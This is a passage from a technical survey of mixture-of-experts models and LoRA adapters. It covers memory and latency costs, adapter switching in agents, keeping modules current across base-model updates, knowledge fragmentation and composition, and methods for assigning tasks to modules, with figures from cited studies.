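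Adding experts takes more memory but hardly any more computation. *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 while the number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion. If each expert has the usual three matrices, the extra 64 add about 2.8 billion stored parameters per layer. Only the router does more work per token, because it scores every expert. In A.X K2 its matrix has about 1.8 million weights, compared with about 350 million in the eight experts that a token uses. The router's extra work can matter in smaller models. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) found that the router added up to 22% to the active parameters of small image generators at 512 experts, and 43% at 1,024.

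Moving data also takes time. Developers spread the experts of a large layer over many GPUs, so a token's vector has to travel to the GPU of each selected expert, and the result has to travel back. With A.X K2's eight experts and vectors of 7,168 16-bit numbers, this could mean about 230 kilobytes per token and layer, or almost 14 megabytes over 60 layers. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a design called LatentMoE, which compresses the vector before sending it. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) counts the parameters of one such layer. With $N$ experts of inner width $m$, token vectors of width $d$ compressed to width $\ell$, and a shared expert of inner width $m_s$, the layer stores

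$$3N\ell m + 2d\ell + dN + 3dm_s$$

parameters, for the experts, the compression matrices, the router and the shared expert. A token that uses $K$ experts replaces $N$ with $K$ in the first term only. Compressing the vectors to a quarter of their width cuts the traffic to a quarter and also shrinks the experts.

### Whether MoE wastes memory

These figures suggest that MoE uses more memory to save computation. But Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, found that MoE models can make better use of a fixed amount of memory than dense networks, in which every token uses all the parameters. They ran more than 280 experiments and fitted formulas that relate performance to the number of active parameters, the amount of training data and the number of experts.

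One way this can happen is through training data. Suppose a dense network and an MoE each store five billion parameters, but the MoE uses only 1.25 billion per token. The MoE can then train on about four times as many tokens with the same computation, and the extra data can make up for using fewer parameters on each token. The advantage depends on a limited computing budget and a good supply of data. The largest models tested had five billion stored parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 560 times as many, so applying the result to the largest current models is a long extrapolation.

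### Offloading, pruning and merging experts

Offloading keeps some experts in main memory and copies them to the GPU when the router selects them. At four bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses up to 52 gigabytes of weights per token. Copying all of that over a connection that carries 64 gigabytes a second would take about 0.8 seconds per token. Offloading therefore works well only if the router keeps choosing experts that are already on the GPU. It is encouraging that DeepSeek-V2-Lite, as noted earlier, sent almost every exam question to the same four experts in one layer, but load balancing works against this by spreading tokens across more experts.

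Adapters are much easier to offload. A rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-32B takes about 550 megabytes at 16 bits and crosses the same connection in under a hundredth of a second. One transfer is then enough for a whole stage of a job, which may be thousands of tokens long.

Pruning permanently deletes experts or parts of them. In two experiments described earlier, leaving out the least-used quarter of the experts lowered a Tencent model's MMLU score, and pruned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed widely in programming ability depending on which texts researchers used to decide what to keep. Pruning is therefore safest for a developer who needs only a few of a model's abilities.

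Developers can also merge experts instead of deleting them, as *SLEM* (2026) proposes. In OLMoE, one of its test models, experts hold about 6.4 billion of the 6.9 billion parameters, so merging them in pairs would remove about 47% of the stored weights without changing the number of active parameters. Merging also combines separately learned weights in one module, so some of the interference that hurt merged adapters could return.

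### The running cost of routed adapters

A single LoRA adapter need not slow a model down, because a developer can add $BA$ to the base matrix before use. When a router weights several adapters by the input, the effective matrix, $W_0 + \sum_i \omega_i(x)B_iA_i$, is different for every input, so the adapters cannot be merged in advance and the system has to run them separately each time. Routing by task label avoids this, as Zhu and colleagues showed in their comparison of routers.

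In *Elastic Mixture of Rank-Wise Experts for Knowledge Reuse in Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of combining adapters for LLaMA2-7B. One added the adapters up in advance, and the other ran all of them and blended their outputs. Blending gave results 4.13% better on mathematics problems in Chinese and 3.88% better on writing code from Chinese instructions. However, its latency grew with each adapter, while the summed version's stayed constant. With eight adapters, blending had up to 1.84 times the latency of the summed version.

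Eight rank-32 adapters on a 4096 × 4096 matrix add 12.5% to the multiplications, which alone would cause a much smaller slowdown. Much of the delay probably comes from running many small matrix operations, which use a GPU less efficiently than one large operation.

Systems can limit the growth by running only some of the adapters. MixLoRA, one of the designs that Yuan and colleagues compare, uses the two adapters with the highest scores, so only the router's work increases as adapters are added. Wu and colleagues treat each column of $B$, with its matching row of $A$, as an expert and run a fixed number of these per token. Their router has to score every expert, which makes 256 scores per token with eight rank-32 adapters. On a 4096 × 4096 matrix, this router has half as many weights as all the adapters together.

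A system can serve many tasks at once without blending, because all requests in a batch can share the computation of $W_0x$ and each request then adds the output of its own adapter. S-LoRA, a serving system from 2023, keeps all adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need. It served 2,000 adapters from a single GPU with little loss of speed. Speed therefore depends much less on how many adapters a system stores than on how many each token uses.

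### Switching adapters in the middle of a job

A language model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. An adapter on the attention matrices changes how the model computes these keys and values, and adapters in earlier layers change the vectors it computes them from. When WeAct switches adapters, the saved keys and values no longer match the model's weights, so the system must reprocess the retained conversation.

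For Qwen3-32B and a 32,000-token conversation, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, as many as generating more than 20,000 new tokens. It is much faster than generating them, because a GPU can process the old tokens in parallel. WeAct also shortens the conversation by keeping the original task and the latest five user or tool messages in full and replacing the contents of older tool results with placeholders.

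Shi and colleagues timed 50 runs per method on web-research questions, running one task at a time on identical hardware. Controlling the adapters and rebuilding the cache took 2.8% of the running time when the software prescribed the order of the adapters and 8.2% when the model chose them itself. The second share is probably larger because that method returns to the base model between adapters.

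Both versions still finished sooner on average than the fully fine-tuned model, by 20.3% with prescribed switching and 33.4% when the model chose. Switching itself cannot make an agent faster, so the gain must come from differences in how the agents worked. Logs from the main benchmarks support this. On GAIA, a test of general tool use, the shared adapter spent an average of 775 seconds per task on model calls, compared with 364 for the model-led version and 181 for prescribed switching. These times include retries, which the shared adapter needed on 26% of tasks and the two WeAct versions on 5% and 2%. For agents like these, the number of steps and retries affects speed more than a few switches do. A job that switched every few sentences would lose much more time to switching, and a busy server would also have to rebuild caches for many conversations at once.

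### Keeping modules up to date

An adapter works properly only with the base model that it trained on. Suppose an update to the base changes a weight matrix by $\Delta$ and, through changes in earlier layers, changes that matrix's input from $h$ to $h + \epsilon$. The adapted layer's output then changes by

$$\Delta(h+\epsilon) + (W_0 + BA)\,\epsilon$$

and training never gave $B$ and $A$ a chance to allow for either term. A small update may do little harm, but only a new test of each adapter can show this.

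In 2025 Apple let outside developers train adapters for its on-device language model, which has about three billion parameters. Each adapter takes about 160 megabytes. Apple compresses the base model to about two bits per weight, or roughly 750 megabytes, so five adapters take more space than the model itself. Each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so developers have to train a new one when Apple updates the model.

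Base models change often, and sometimes their structure does too. K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that K3.1 Pro also replaces some of K3's full attention layers with sparse ones. An adapter made for K3 would therefore be applied to different weights throughout K3.1 Pro, and some layers might lack the matrix it modifies.

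Adding or refreshing one ability with a separate adapter takes little computation, as WeAct showed with its code and writing adapters. But a new version of the base model can cancel much of this saving if all the adapters have to be retrained. By WeAct's figures, that takes almost as much computation as fine-tuning the whole base on all the data. The developer must also have kept the training data for every task, including tasks that nobody has worked on for years.

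Moonshot AI took the opposite approach and trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of domains in one set of weights. There are no adapters to carry over to the next version, but each further round of training can affect every domain, and users have to download the whole model again. That download is 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, compared with about 550 megabytes for one new rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-32B.

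## How separate modules fragment knowledge

Separate modules can also reduce quality, as Lin and colleagues suggest when they warn that hand-assigned modules may fragment knowledge. Fragmentation can mean five different losses. Dividing a fixed number of parameters among modules can leave each one too small, and dividing the training data can leave each one with too few examples. Modules trained separately may all learn the same thing, or fail to benefit from what another module has learned. Finally, a system may fail at a job that needs two modules that never trained together, even if it has plenty of parameters and data.

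### Divided capacity

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, studied an extreme case of division, in which a developer fine-tunes an MoE model by giving every expert its own LoRA adapter. Suppose a layer has $E$ experts, each expert's matrix has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and all the adapters together may have $\mathcal{B}$ parameters. If the experts share this budget equally, each adapter has rank

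$$r = \frac{\mathcal{B}}{E\,(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})}$$

With a fixed parameter budget, the rank of each expert's adapter falls as $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of experts. A budget that allows one adapter of rank 256 gives 64 experts only rank 4 each. If the router picks eight experts per token, adapters with a total rank of 32 act on that token, an eighth of the single adapter's rank.

Lee and colleagues used rank-2 adapters in most of their experiments. They estimated that each update in OLMoE used an average of 1.77 independent directions. Rank-64 adapters, with about 32 times as many parameters, used 46.8. The rank-2 adapters thus used nearly all the directions available to them, although an update can spread over many directions without all of them being useful.

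Their remedy, ACE, looks for experts whose adapters do similar things and gives each group of them one larger adapter. After 150 training steps, it feeds the same 10,000 tokens to every adapter in a layer. Let $Z_i$ hold what adapter $i$ adds to the output, with one row per token and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The similarity of adapters $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|Z_i^{\top}Z_j\|_F^2}{\|Z_i^{\top}Z_i\|_F\,\|Z_j^{\top}Z_j\|_F}$$

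which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the overall size of each adapter's output. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the experts into groups. The shared adapter of a group gets the sum of its members' ranks, so the number of parameters stays the same. A typical group in OLMoE had 23 experts and therefore an adapter of rank 46 instead of 23 adapters of rank 2.

The table gives OLMoE's average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning.

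| Arrangement of the adapters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One per expert | 74.11% |
| One per group of similar experts (ACE) | 75.61% |
| One per random group of experts | 74.72% |
| One per group of similar experts, without adding up the ranks | 72.63% |
| One for all experts in the layer | 73.57% |

Random groups gave about 40% of ACE's gain, so part of the benefit comes from pooling alone. Sharing adapters without adding up the ranks did worse than keeping them separate, which is good evidence that rank was the bottleneck. A single adapter for the whole layer also did worse than separate ones, so some separation was useful. Only a little was needed, since the best score in a further sweep, 75.82%, came from the setting with the fewest groups, 46 across the whole model. ACE also improved two other models, by 0.5 and 1.9 points. Grouping replaces many small matrix operations with a few large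 ones, which made training 1.31 to 1.48 times as fast on the four models tested, at the same peak memory.

Dividing capacity limits a designer less when each task gets its own adapter. A total rank of 256 could not give 300 capabilities even rank 1 each, but the designer can raise the total because adapters take little storage. The limit is harder for modules that must all stay in GPU memory, such as experts and branches. An example is probably the three-way split of a Tencent model, which left 32 experts for text and reduced MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing.

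### Divided training signal

An expert's adapter learns only from the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router picks $k$ of $E$ experts for each token and balances its choices, each adapter trains on $k/E$ of the tokens. That is 12.5% with eight of 64 experts and 3.1% with eight of 256, the setup in the largest model that Lee and colleagues tested. Real routers distribute tokens unevenly, so some adapters train on far fewer.

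Grouping largely removes this division. If a router chose eight of 64 experts at random for each token, 98% of tokens would reach at least one expert in a group of 23. In OLMoE, ACE cut the relative spread of gradient sizes between adapters from 1.45 to 0.53 in one of each expert's matrices, and the share of adapter rows with no gradient from 3.2% to 1.2%. Since ACE increases both the rank and the number of tokens per adapter, it is unclear how much each contributes to its gain in accuracy.

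Giving each of eight adapters 12.5% of the tokens need not be harmful, because common patterns still reach all of them. The division matters more for rare patterns. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses one per token, and a rare word occurs 6,400 times during pre-training. If the router spreads these occurrences evenly, each expert gets 100 of them, and what one expert learns about the word does not reach the others. Adding experts without adding data leaves each one with even fewer examples.

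Su, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MaskMoE*, reduced fragmentation in pre-training by fixing which experts each token can use. Before training starts, their method assigns each rare token to one expert at random, so that all its examples stay in one place, and allows several experts for each common token. They trained models with 468 million active parameters each on 100 billion tokens. With one MoE layer, the method reached a perplexity of 6.48, compared with 6.62 for an ordinary MoE. MaskMoE also has a shared expert, but that cannot explain the gain, since an MoE with a shared expert and no assignment reached only 6.72. With 12 MoE layers the gap halved, to 6.11 against 6.18. Scattering rare tokens across experts therefore raised perplexity by only about 1% to 2% in these tests.

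Tasks with little training data are often prone to overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Meta's translation project for some 200 languages, described in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), had this problem. Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale measured it on 53 languages in *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2022). They replaced every other feed-forward part of a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model with 64 experts, two of which process each token. The table covers languages with fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs of training data. The score, chrF++, measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one in characters and words.

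| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no dropout | 31.6 | 46.5 |
| MoE, no dropout | 29.7 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary network, best dropout | 33.1 | 47.9 |
| MoE, best dropout | 32.5 | 47.7 |
| MoE, dropout and random skipping of experts | 33.4 | 48.3 |

Without dropout, the MoE scored 1.9 and 2.8 points below the ordinary network on these languages. Across all languages, it tied with the ordinary network when translating from English and scored 0.6 points lower when translating into English. Translation from English overfitted severely into Kikongo but not into French. Dropout closed most of the gap, and skipping an expert's output for a random tenth of the tokens closed the rest. A gate that could send a token to a shared feed-forward network instead of the experts did better still, scoring 35.7 and 49.2, but needed more computation.

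It is unclear how much of the overfitting comes from separation. Elbayad and colleagues attribute it to training a large network on repeated passes over a small dataset, and *No Language Left Behind* reports that low-resource languages also start to overfit when developers simply enlarge the model. Separation could add to the problem, since an expert that processes mostly one low-resource language has little other data to stop it from memorising. Sharing, by contrast, helped in the GLUE experiments described earlier, where the smallest task gained seven points from a shared model.

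### Knowledge learned twice

Adapters that train separately may each have to learn the same thing. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, examined this in systems that store each document in its own adapter and merge the relevant adapters to answer a question. Developers usually train such an adapter on questions about its document, so it learns both the document's facts and how to answer questions in the right form. Suppose each of $k$ adapters consists of the same answering behaviour $T$ and its own facts $D_i$. Adding them gives

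$$kT + \sum_i D_i$$

which applies the answering behaviour $k$ times. Averaging applies it once but shrinks each document's facts to $1/k$ of their original size.

The alternative is to train one adapter for the answering behaviour first, freeze it, and train each document's adapter on top of it, with a penalty if both adapters respond to the same input directions. The system then loads the answering adapter once and averages the document adapters. In tests with three Llama models and one to ten documents, performance usually changed less with the number of documents than with ordinary document adapters. The effect varied between datasets, and putting the documents' text in the prompt was still competitive in some cases. This method still averages the facts, so it can remove only the damage from repeated answering behaviour.

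*LatentSkill* (2026) reports a similar result for agents in a simulated household. It merged an adapter for examining objects with one for picking them up, including the parts they shared only once. The merged adapter succeeded in 25 of 31 tasks, compared with 21 for the examining adapter alone. The sample is small, so the result shows only that such a merge can work.

### Knowledge not passed on

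If tasks share some knowledge, a method that forces their modules to differ can destroy what they have in common. Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, studied this in HydraLoRA's layout, with one shared matrix $A$ and a separate $B_i$ for each task $i$. Many methods reduce conflict by adding a penalty such as

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} \|B_i^{\top}B_j\|_F^2$$

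which is zero when the tasks write their updates in directions at right angles to each other. In a test with 16 sets of $B$ matrices, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.25$ raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by 1.7 points, to 38.0%. A penalty four times as strong took 1.8 points off again.

They explain the reversal by splitting each $B_i$ into singular components, rank-one pieces ordered by size. They find 89% of the alignment between tasks in the largest fifth of the components and 3% in the smallest half, and conclude that the large components hold the shared knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their alignment score multiplies the similarity of two components' directions by the components' sizes. The largest fifth holds 54% of the total size and the smallest half 22%. By a rough calculation, if directions were equally similar at every size, the largest fifth would still account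 for about 90% of the alignment and the smallest half for about 2%.

The accuracy results test the idea more directly. Their method, mtLoRA, keeps the penalty but gives a component of size $\sigma$ the weight

$$w(\sigma) = e^{-\sigma/\bar\sigma}$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average size. A component three times the average size gets a weight of 0.05, and one a third of the average gets 0.72, so the method mainly pushes the small components apart. Adding this penalty raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 63.2% to 63.8%. It helped most on photographs of species, by 1.4 points, and did nothing on a set of instruction-following tasks. Forcing all components apart does seem to harm sharing, but the measured benefit of sparing the large ones is small.

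The same study reports a much larger loss that reflects naive merging rather than fragmentation. On DOTA, a collection of aerial images, averaging all the tasks' adapters into one gave an accuracy of 88.2% with five tasks, 12.0% with ten and 2.0% with 15. With 15 tasks, averaging shrinks each update to a fifteenth of its size and adds 14 unrelated ones. A separate adapter for each task scored 94.5% throughout, the best result in this test. A router also restored most of the loss. The shared-$A$ design scored 18.0% when it weighted all tasks equally and 89.0% when a router chose the weights, and mtLoRA reached 91.7%.

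Isolated modules can also pass on knowledge in one direction. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) stacks the adapters of all skills and connects them through a small matrix $G$:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i,j} B_i\, G_{ij}\, A_j$$

Plain addition corresponds to a $G$ that connects each $A$ only to its own $B$. READ instead trains the new skill's row of $G$, so that the new $B$ can use what the old $A$ matrices extract from the input. It fixes at zero the entries that would feed the new $A$'s output into an old $B$. The lateral connections of progressive networks also run from old modules to new ones, but READ merges everything into one update. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, READ averaged 0.783 with Llama-3.2-3B, against 0.605 for the best alternative that also ends in one set of weights. The merged update still acts on every input, so the new skill's output also reaches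 old tasks, which are less protected than with separate adapters.

### Tasks that need two modules at once

Two modules can each work well alone and still fail at a task that needs both. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live, then asked where a person's spouse lives. They combined the adapters either by averaging them or by using a router that weights each adapter by how well the current token matches that adapter's main input directions. Accuracy stayed below 10% on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

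They also prove, for a one-layer network, that adding two such adapters cannot chain the facts. Each adapter changes the answer to one kind of question. If Anna is married to Ben and Ben lives in Oslo, the question "Where does Anna's spouse live?" partly resembles the questions that each adapter responds to. The network therefore outputs a blend of "Ben" and "Oslo", and nothing feeds the first answer into the second lookup. Real models have many layers and can write down intermediate answers, so the proof only suggests why they fail. Separation may not be the whole cause either, since language models often struggle to chain facts even without adapters.

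Composition worked when the two adapters had some training in common. Chen, Hoang and colleagues trained both on extra examples about invented people, including solutions that worked through both steps, and accuracy ranged from 73.5% to 95.1%. Without the step-by-step wording, it stayed between 1% and 12%. When only one adapter had the extra examples, it was between 9% and 35%. Worked solutions about other relations, such as where someone studies, helped almost as much on most models. So neither adapter had to be trained on the other's facts, but both had to be trained to combine facts, which duplicated some of the training.

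Bohdal, Ozay and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models*, tested pairs of everyday tasks on three models small enough for a phone. One pair asks for a summary of a conversation in another language, and another asks for a reply in a given tone. The table gives the share of outputs that a larger language model judged correct.

| Arrangement | Translated summary | Reply in a given tone | Extra storage per pair | Passes through the model |
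|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.4% | 33.7% | None | 1 |
| Average of the two adapters | 0.3% | 41.9% | None | 1 |
| One adapter after the other | 72.9% | 45.8% | None | 2 |
| New adapter for the pair | 49.9% | 47.1% | 57 MB | 1 |
| Average plus a small trained correction | 65.2% | 45.4% | 0.32 MB | 1 |

Averaging the two adapters destroyed the ability to write translated summaries, but running them one after the other gave the best result of all. The adapters therefore still held the knowledge, but merging them made it unusable. For replies in a given tone, the way the adapters were combined mattered little, so failure on one pair does not predict failure on another. The small correction needed training examples of the combined task, and using one correction for all four kinds of pair halved the score on translated summaries, to 32.6%.

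A system that uses modules in turn must switch between them at the right moment. Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, tested this with two invented notations, Fauxjson and Fauxthon, which are the data format JSON and the programming language Python with their symbols and keywords swapped around. An agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to convert a data file and then write a program to process it. Ge trained one adapter for each notation, on separate datasets, and a fused adapter on both. Each figure is the number of tasks solved out of 50.

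| Arrangement | JSON and Python | Fauxjson and Python | JSON and Fauxthon | Fauxjson and Fauxthon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| One fused adapter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Software switches by file type | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 |
| Model switches by itself | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 |

If the two skills succeeded independently, the self-switching model would solve 37/50 × 30/50 of the tasks that need both, or about 22 out of 50, but it solved only four. The estimate of 22 is probably too high, because the model got its 37 by writing ordinary Python with the Fauxjson adapter still loaded, which does not help when the program must be in Fauxthon.

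The simple switching rule came much closer to its prediction. It solved eight of 50 tasks, compared with about 11 expected from its separate scores, and chance could easily produce that difference. The two adapters therefore worked together about as well as expected from their separate scores, and most of the self-switching model's shortfall probably came from how it chose adapters. Ge used one model and one training run, and the difference between four and eight solved tasks is too small to rank the two methods.

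The fused adapter, the obvious way to avoid fragmentation, failed every task. Outside the agent setting, it was better at both notations than the specialists, converting 44 of 50 files correctly compared with their 23. In the agent setting, it had forgotten ordinary Python and JSON and wrote Fauxthon programs that ran but gave wrong results. Training two skills together is not enough for a model to use them in a longer job. WeAct's adapters probably switched more smoothly because each one trained on sessions that included the earlier stages, whereas neither of Ge's two adapters trained on the other's output.

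### What grows with the number of modules

The number of possible pairs among $n$ modules is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Three modules form three pairs, but thirty form 435. If every pair needed its own 57-megabyte adapter, as in the phone experiment, 30 modules would need about 25 gigabytes of pair adapters and 300 would need about 2.6 terabytes. The small corrections would take only 14 gigabytes for 300 modules, but each one was trained on 10,000 examples of its own pair of tasks. Thirty modules also form 4,060 combinations of three, for jobs that need three modules together.

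With hundreds of modules, there are too many combinations for a designer to build or test each one by hand. Users may never need most of them, and an untested combination may still work, since adapters can run in turn without a module for the pair. The number of combinations is also not a reason to share all the parameters, because a shared network has just as many pairs of tasks that could interfere. Training it on a mixture of all the tasks does at least expose it to every task without anyone having to list the pairs.

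The evidence from large numbers of modules concerns storing them, not combining them. Tian, Ledent and Sun went up to 100 tasks, where separate adapters still scored 87.0% and the average of those adapters scored 0.3%. But they made the tasks by dividing one dataset of species photographs, and each photograph needs only one adapter. Chen, Hoang and colleagues added more one-step and two-step tasks to their collection of adapters and found that composition remained very difficult. Bohdal and colleagues combined at most three tasks, Ge had two adapters, and WeAct had four. The claim that separate modules fragment knowledge at hundreds of capabilities therefore extrapolates from jobs that use only a few.

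## Deciding which module learns what

The systems in those tests had so few modules that a person could define each one. This gets harder as capabilities multiply, because the designer has to guess where one task ends and another begins, and a new capability may need parts of two existing modules. For example, an agent that learns to check its sources while drafting a report needs parts of both a search module and a writing module. The designer can train either module on the new behaviour, which may damage what that module already does, or add a third. Each further capability requires another such decision, with more modules to consider.

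### How stable hand-drawn boundaries are

Shi and colleagues ran into this problem before settling on planning, searching and writing. They used GPT-5.4 to label messages from recorded research sessions, starting with six labels: retrieval, reasoning, verification, planning, code and writing. They then adjusted the definitions and labelled the same messages again.

Stricter rules for verification changed the labels of only 4 of 80 messages, but narrowing the label for recaps of known facts and broadening verification changed 36 of 78. Another revision changed the labels of 11 of 78 messages while the total for each label hardly moved, so individual labels can change even when the totals are stable. The same lookup could count as gathering a detail or as checking a candidate answer. Rules centred on web browsing produced more verification labels in one dataset and fewer in another.

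In WeAct, each message trains only the adapter for its label. If the finer labels from a trial had been used, a small change in wording would have changed which adapter learned from almost half of the messages. Shi and colleagues therefore assigned all work with outside evidence to one search adapter. The final boundaries mostly follow visible events, such as the first search and the start of the final answer. The trial measured only how labels changed, so it is not evidence that finer adapters would have performed worse.

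They also expect trouble with general abilities such as reasoning, which several stages of a job may need. WeAct loads one adapter at a time, so a reasoning adapter could not be active alongside the search adapter.

### What manual assignment does well

With manual assignment, the designer knows before training which weights a dataset can change, and can confirm afterwards that the other modules have not changed. Retraining WeAct's writing adapter separately, as described earlier, also raised the score on DeepResearchBench, a test of research reports, from 26.5 to 27.7. The system is easy to audit because every change of adapter appears in the session as a tool call, so a reviewer can see which adapter produced which step. A learned router instead produces a separate set of scores for every token in every layer.

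However, keeping a module's weights fixed does not guarantee that the agent will behave the same way. Shi and colleagues warn that adding or updating one module may change which modules the agent chooses. They add that nobody knows how many adapters an agent can reliably tell apart.

The case for manual assignment is strongest when the boundaries between modules are known in advance. *FlexOlmo* (2025) divides an MoE language model by who owns the training data. Each owner trains an expert on private data without sharing it, and a router built from information about the domains then combines the experts without joint training. Adding the owners' experts to a general expert trained on public data improved results by a relative 41% on average. The combined model also beat a standard MoE trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. If an owner withdraws permission, their expert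 can be removed without retraining the model, because no other expert learned from that data.

### Grouping similar tasks

Designers can also use measurements to decide which tasks share a module. In *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning via Progressive Task-Specific Adaptation*, Gangwar, Rangi and colleagues (2026) give all tasks the same adapters in the early layers of an image model and split the tasks into smaller groups towards the output, so the adapters form a tree. This design fits the earlier finding that captioning helped other tasks in an early block and hurt them in a late one.

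To choose the groups, they freeze the pretrained model and train a small output network for each task. They then compute each task's gradient on the frozen weights, without applying it, and compare the gradients in pairs:

$$\text{sim}(g, g') = \cos\!\left(\frac{g}{|g|+|g'|},\; \frac{g'}{|g|+|g'|}\right)$$

The method gives each task its own adapters in the last layers, then merges the groups that score best, working back towards the input. A grouping's score is the sum of every task's average similarity to the other tasks in its group. Similarity is the cosine, taken after an entry-by-entry division that stops a few very large entries from dominating it.

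The tests used two image collections, PASCAL with four tasks and NYUD-v2 with three. The tasks include labelling objects and estimating surface orientation. The table gives the average percentage change relative to fully fine-tuning one model per task. All adapter designs in a column have the same number of trainable parameters.

| Arrangement | PASCAL | NYUD-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters shared by all tasks | +1.36 | −1.54 |
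| Separate adapters for each task | +3.36 | −0.63 |
| Tree, with similar tasks grouped | +3.97 | −0.12 |
| Tree, with less similar tasks grouped | +3.14 | −0.90 |

Choosing the wrong groups lowered the tree's performance by about 0.8 points on each dataset and left it slightly behind separate adapters, so its small lead depends on the measured similarities. The tree needed about 50 billion multiplications to run all four PASCAL tasks, compared with 74 billion for separate adapters and 21 billion for shared ones.

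The tests favoured the method because all the tasks use the same images, and gradient similarity is most reliable when tasks share inputs. The designer still sets the number of groups in each part of the network. Gangwar and colleagues acknowledge that their search for the best grouping becomes impractical with many tasks. Four tasks can be grouped in 15 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in more than 51 trillion.

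A trained router's choices are another clue to which tasks belong together. In *FLAME*, Han, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built an MoE model for predictions from medical records, with one router for each type of data, such as clinical notes or heart recordings. They suggest training tasks together when the routers send them to the same experts. This check takes little compute, but tasks that use the same expert may either help or hurt each other.

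### Reusing an adapter instead of adding one

Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, question whether every new task needs its own adapter. Their method, LiteLoRA, trains a new adapter for the task while the old ones stay frozen. It then freezes the new adapter too and trains a single number, the gate, with a penalty for keeping the adapter. If the old adapters can handle the task, the gate closes and the method deletes the new one.

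LiteLoRA builds on SD-LoRA, which keeps one adapter per task, and was compared with it on three image collections. Each collection was divided into tasks of ten classes, and the models were trained on the tasks in sequence, in three different orders.

| Dataset | Tasks | Adapters kept in each order | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5, 8, 7 | +0.10, +0.10, +0.14 |
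| ImageNet-A | 20 | 6, 14, 13 | +0.90, +0.23, +1.56 |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 6, 7, 6 | +0.42, +0.09, +0.44 |

Many adapters were clearly unnecessary here. But the same 20 tasks from ImageNet-A needed six adapters in one order and 14 in another, so the number kept does not measure how many distinct skills the tasks contain. It also depends on the penalty strength, and raising that from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-100 reduced the number of adapters from ten to one. The designer has to choose the penalty strength instead of deciding about each task.

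LiteLoRA also gives up isolation, because it adds up the remaining adapters and applies them to every input. By the end of training, accuracy on a task had fallen from its best level by an average of 4.7 to 17.3 points. Part of that drop comes from the growing number of classes the model must tell apart. Dieudonné and colleagues also note the risk that a later task will need an adapter the method has already deleted.

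Li, Wu and Ji (2025), in *MoTE*, found a similar pattern when they limited the number of adapters for image classification. One adapter per task gave slightly better results overall than any smaller number. On CIFAR-100 and the image collection VTAB, a single adapter did better than several until the number of adapters passed a threshold. On the more varied ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, accuracy rose steadily with the number of adapters. Two groups of ten photograph classes probably have much more in common than planning and writing do, so these results are weak evidence of how many modules an agent would need.

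FLAME reuses old modules without letting new tasks damage them. It keeps a fixed number of experts and, for each new task, adds an update to each expert's weights. It trains the update with everything older frozen, then compresses it to a low rank. A task learned at stage $k$ always uses

$$W^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} U_j$$

where $W^{(0)}$ is the expert's original matrix and $U_j$ is the update from stage $j$. Later tasks can build on earlier updates, while earlier tasks never use the later ones, so their outputs cannot change. The system must know which task an input belongs to, as with separate adapters. Han and colleagues report that this takes between one-fifth and one-fifteenth as many parameters as fine-tuning, LoRA and a standard method for continual learning.

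*LiT* (2026) avoids assigning tasks to modules by using one adapter for all tasks, on the grounds that separate adapters leave knowledge spread over many modules. On TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks, it reduced forgetting by up to 91% compared with an ordinary shared adapter of the same size.

### Building tasks from a stock of skills

A module can also hold a skill that several tasks use. Polytropon (2022) keeps a set of skill modules, learns which ones each task should use, and averages them to get the task's parameters. A related 2024 method for building adapter libraries trains an adapter for each of many tasks, groups the tasks whose adapters have similar weights, and trains one adapter per group. The system can then choose among the group adapters for new inputs.

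The number of skills needed grows much more slowly than the number of tasks, because tasks can combine skills. Ten skills can form 1,023 combinations, more than enough to give each of 300 capabilities its own. However, sharing skills makes tasks less isolated from each other. If two tasks each use three of the ten skills, chosen at random, they share at least one about 71% of the time, and training either task then changes the other.

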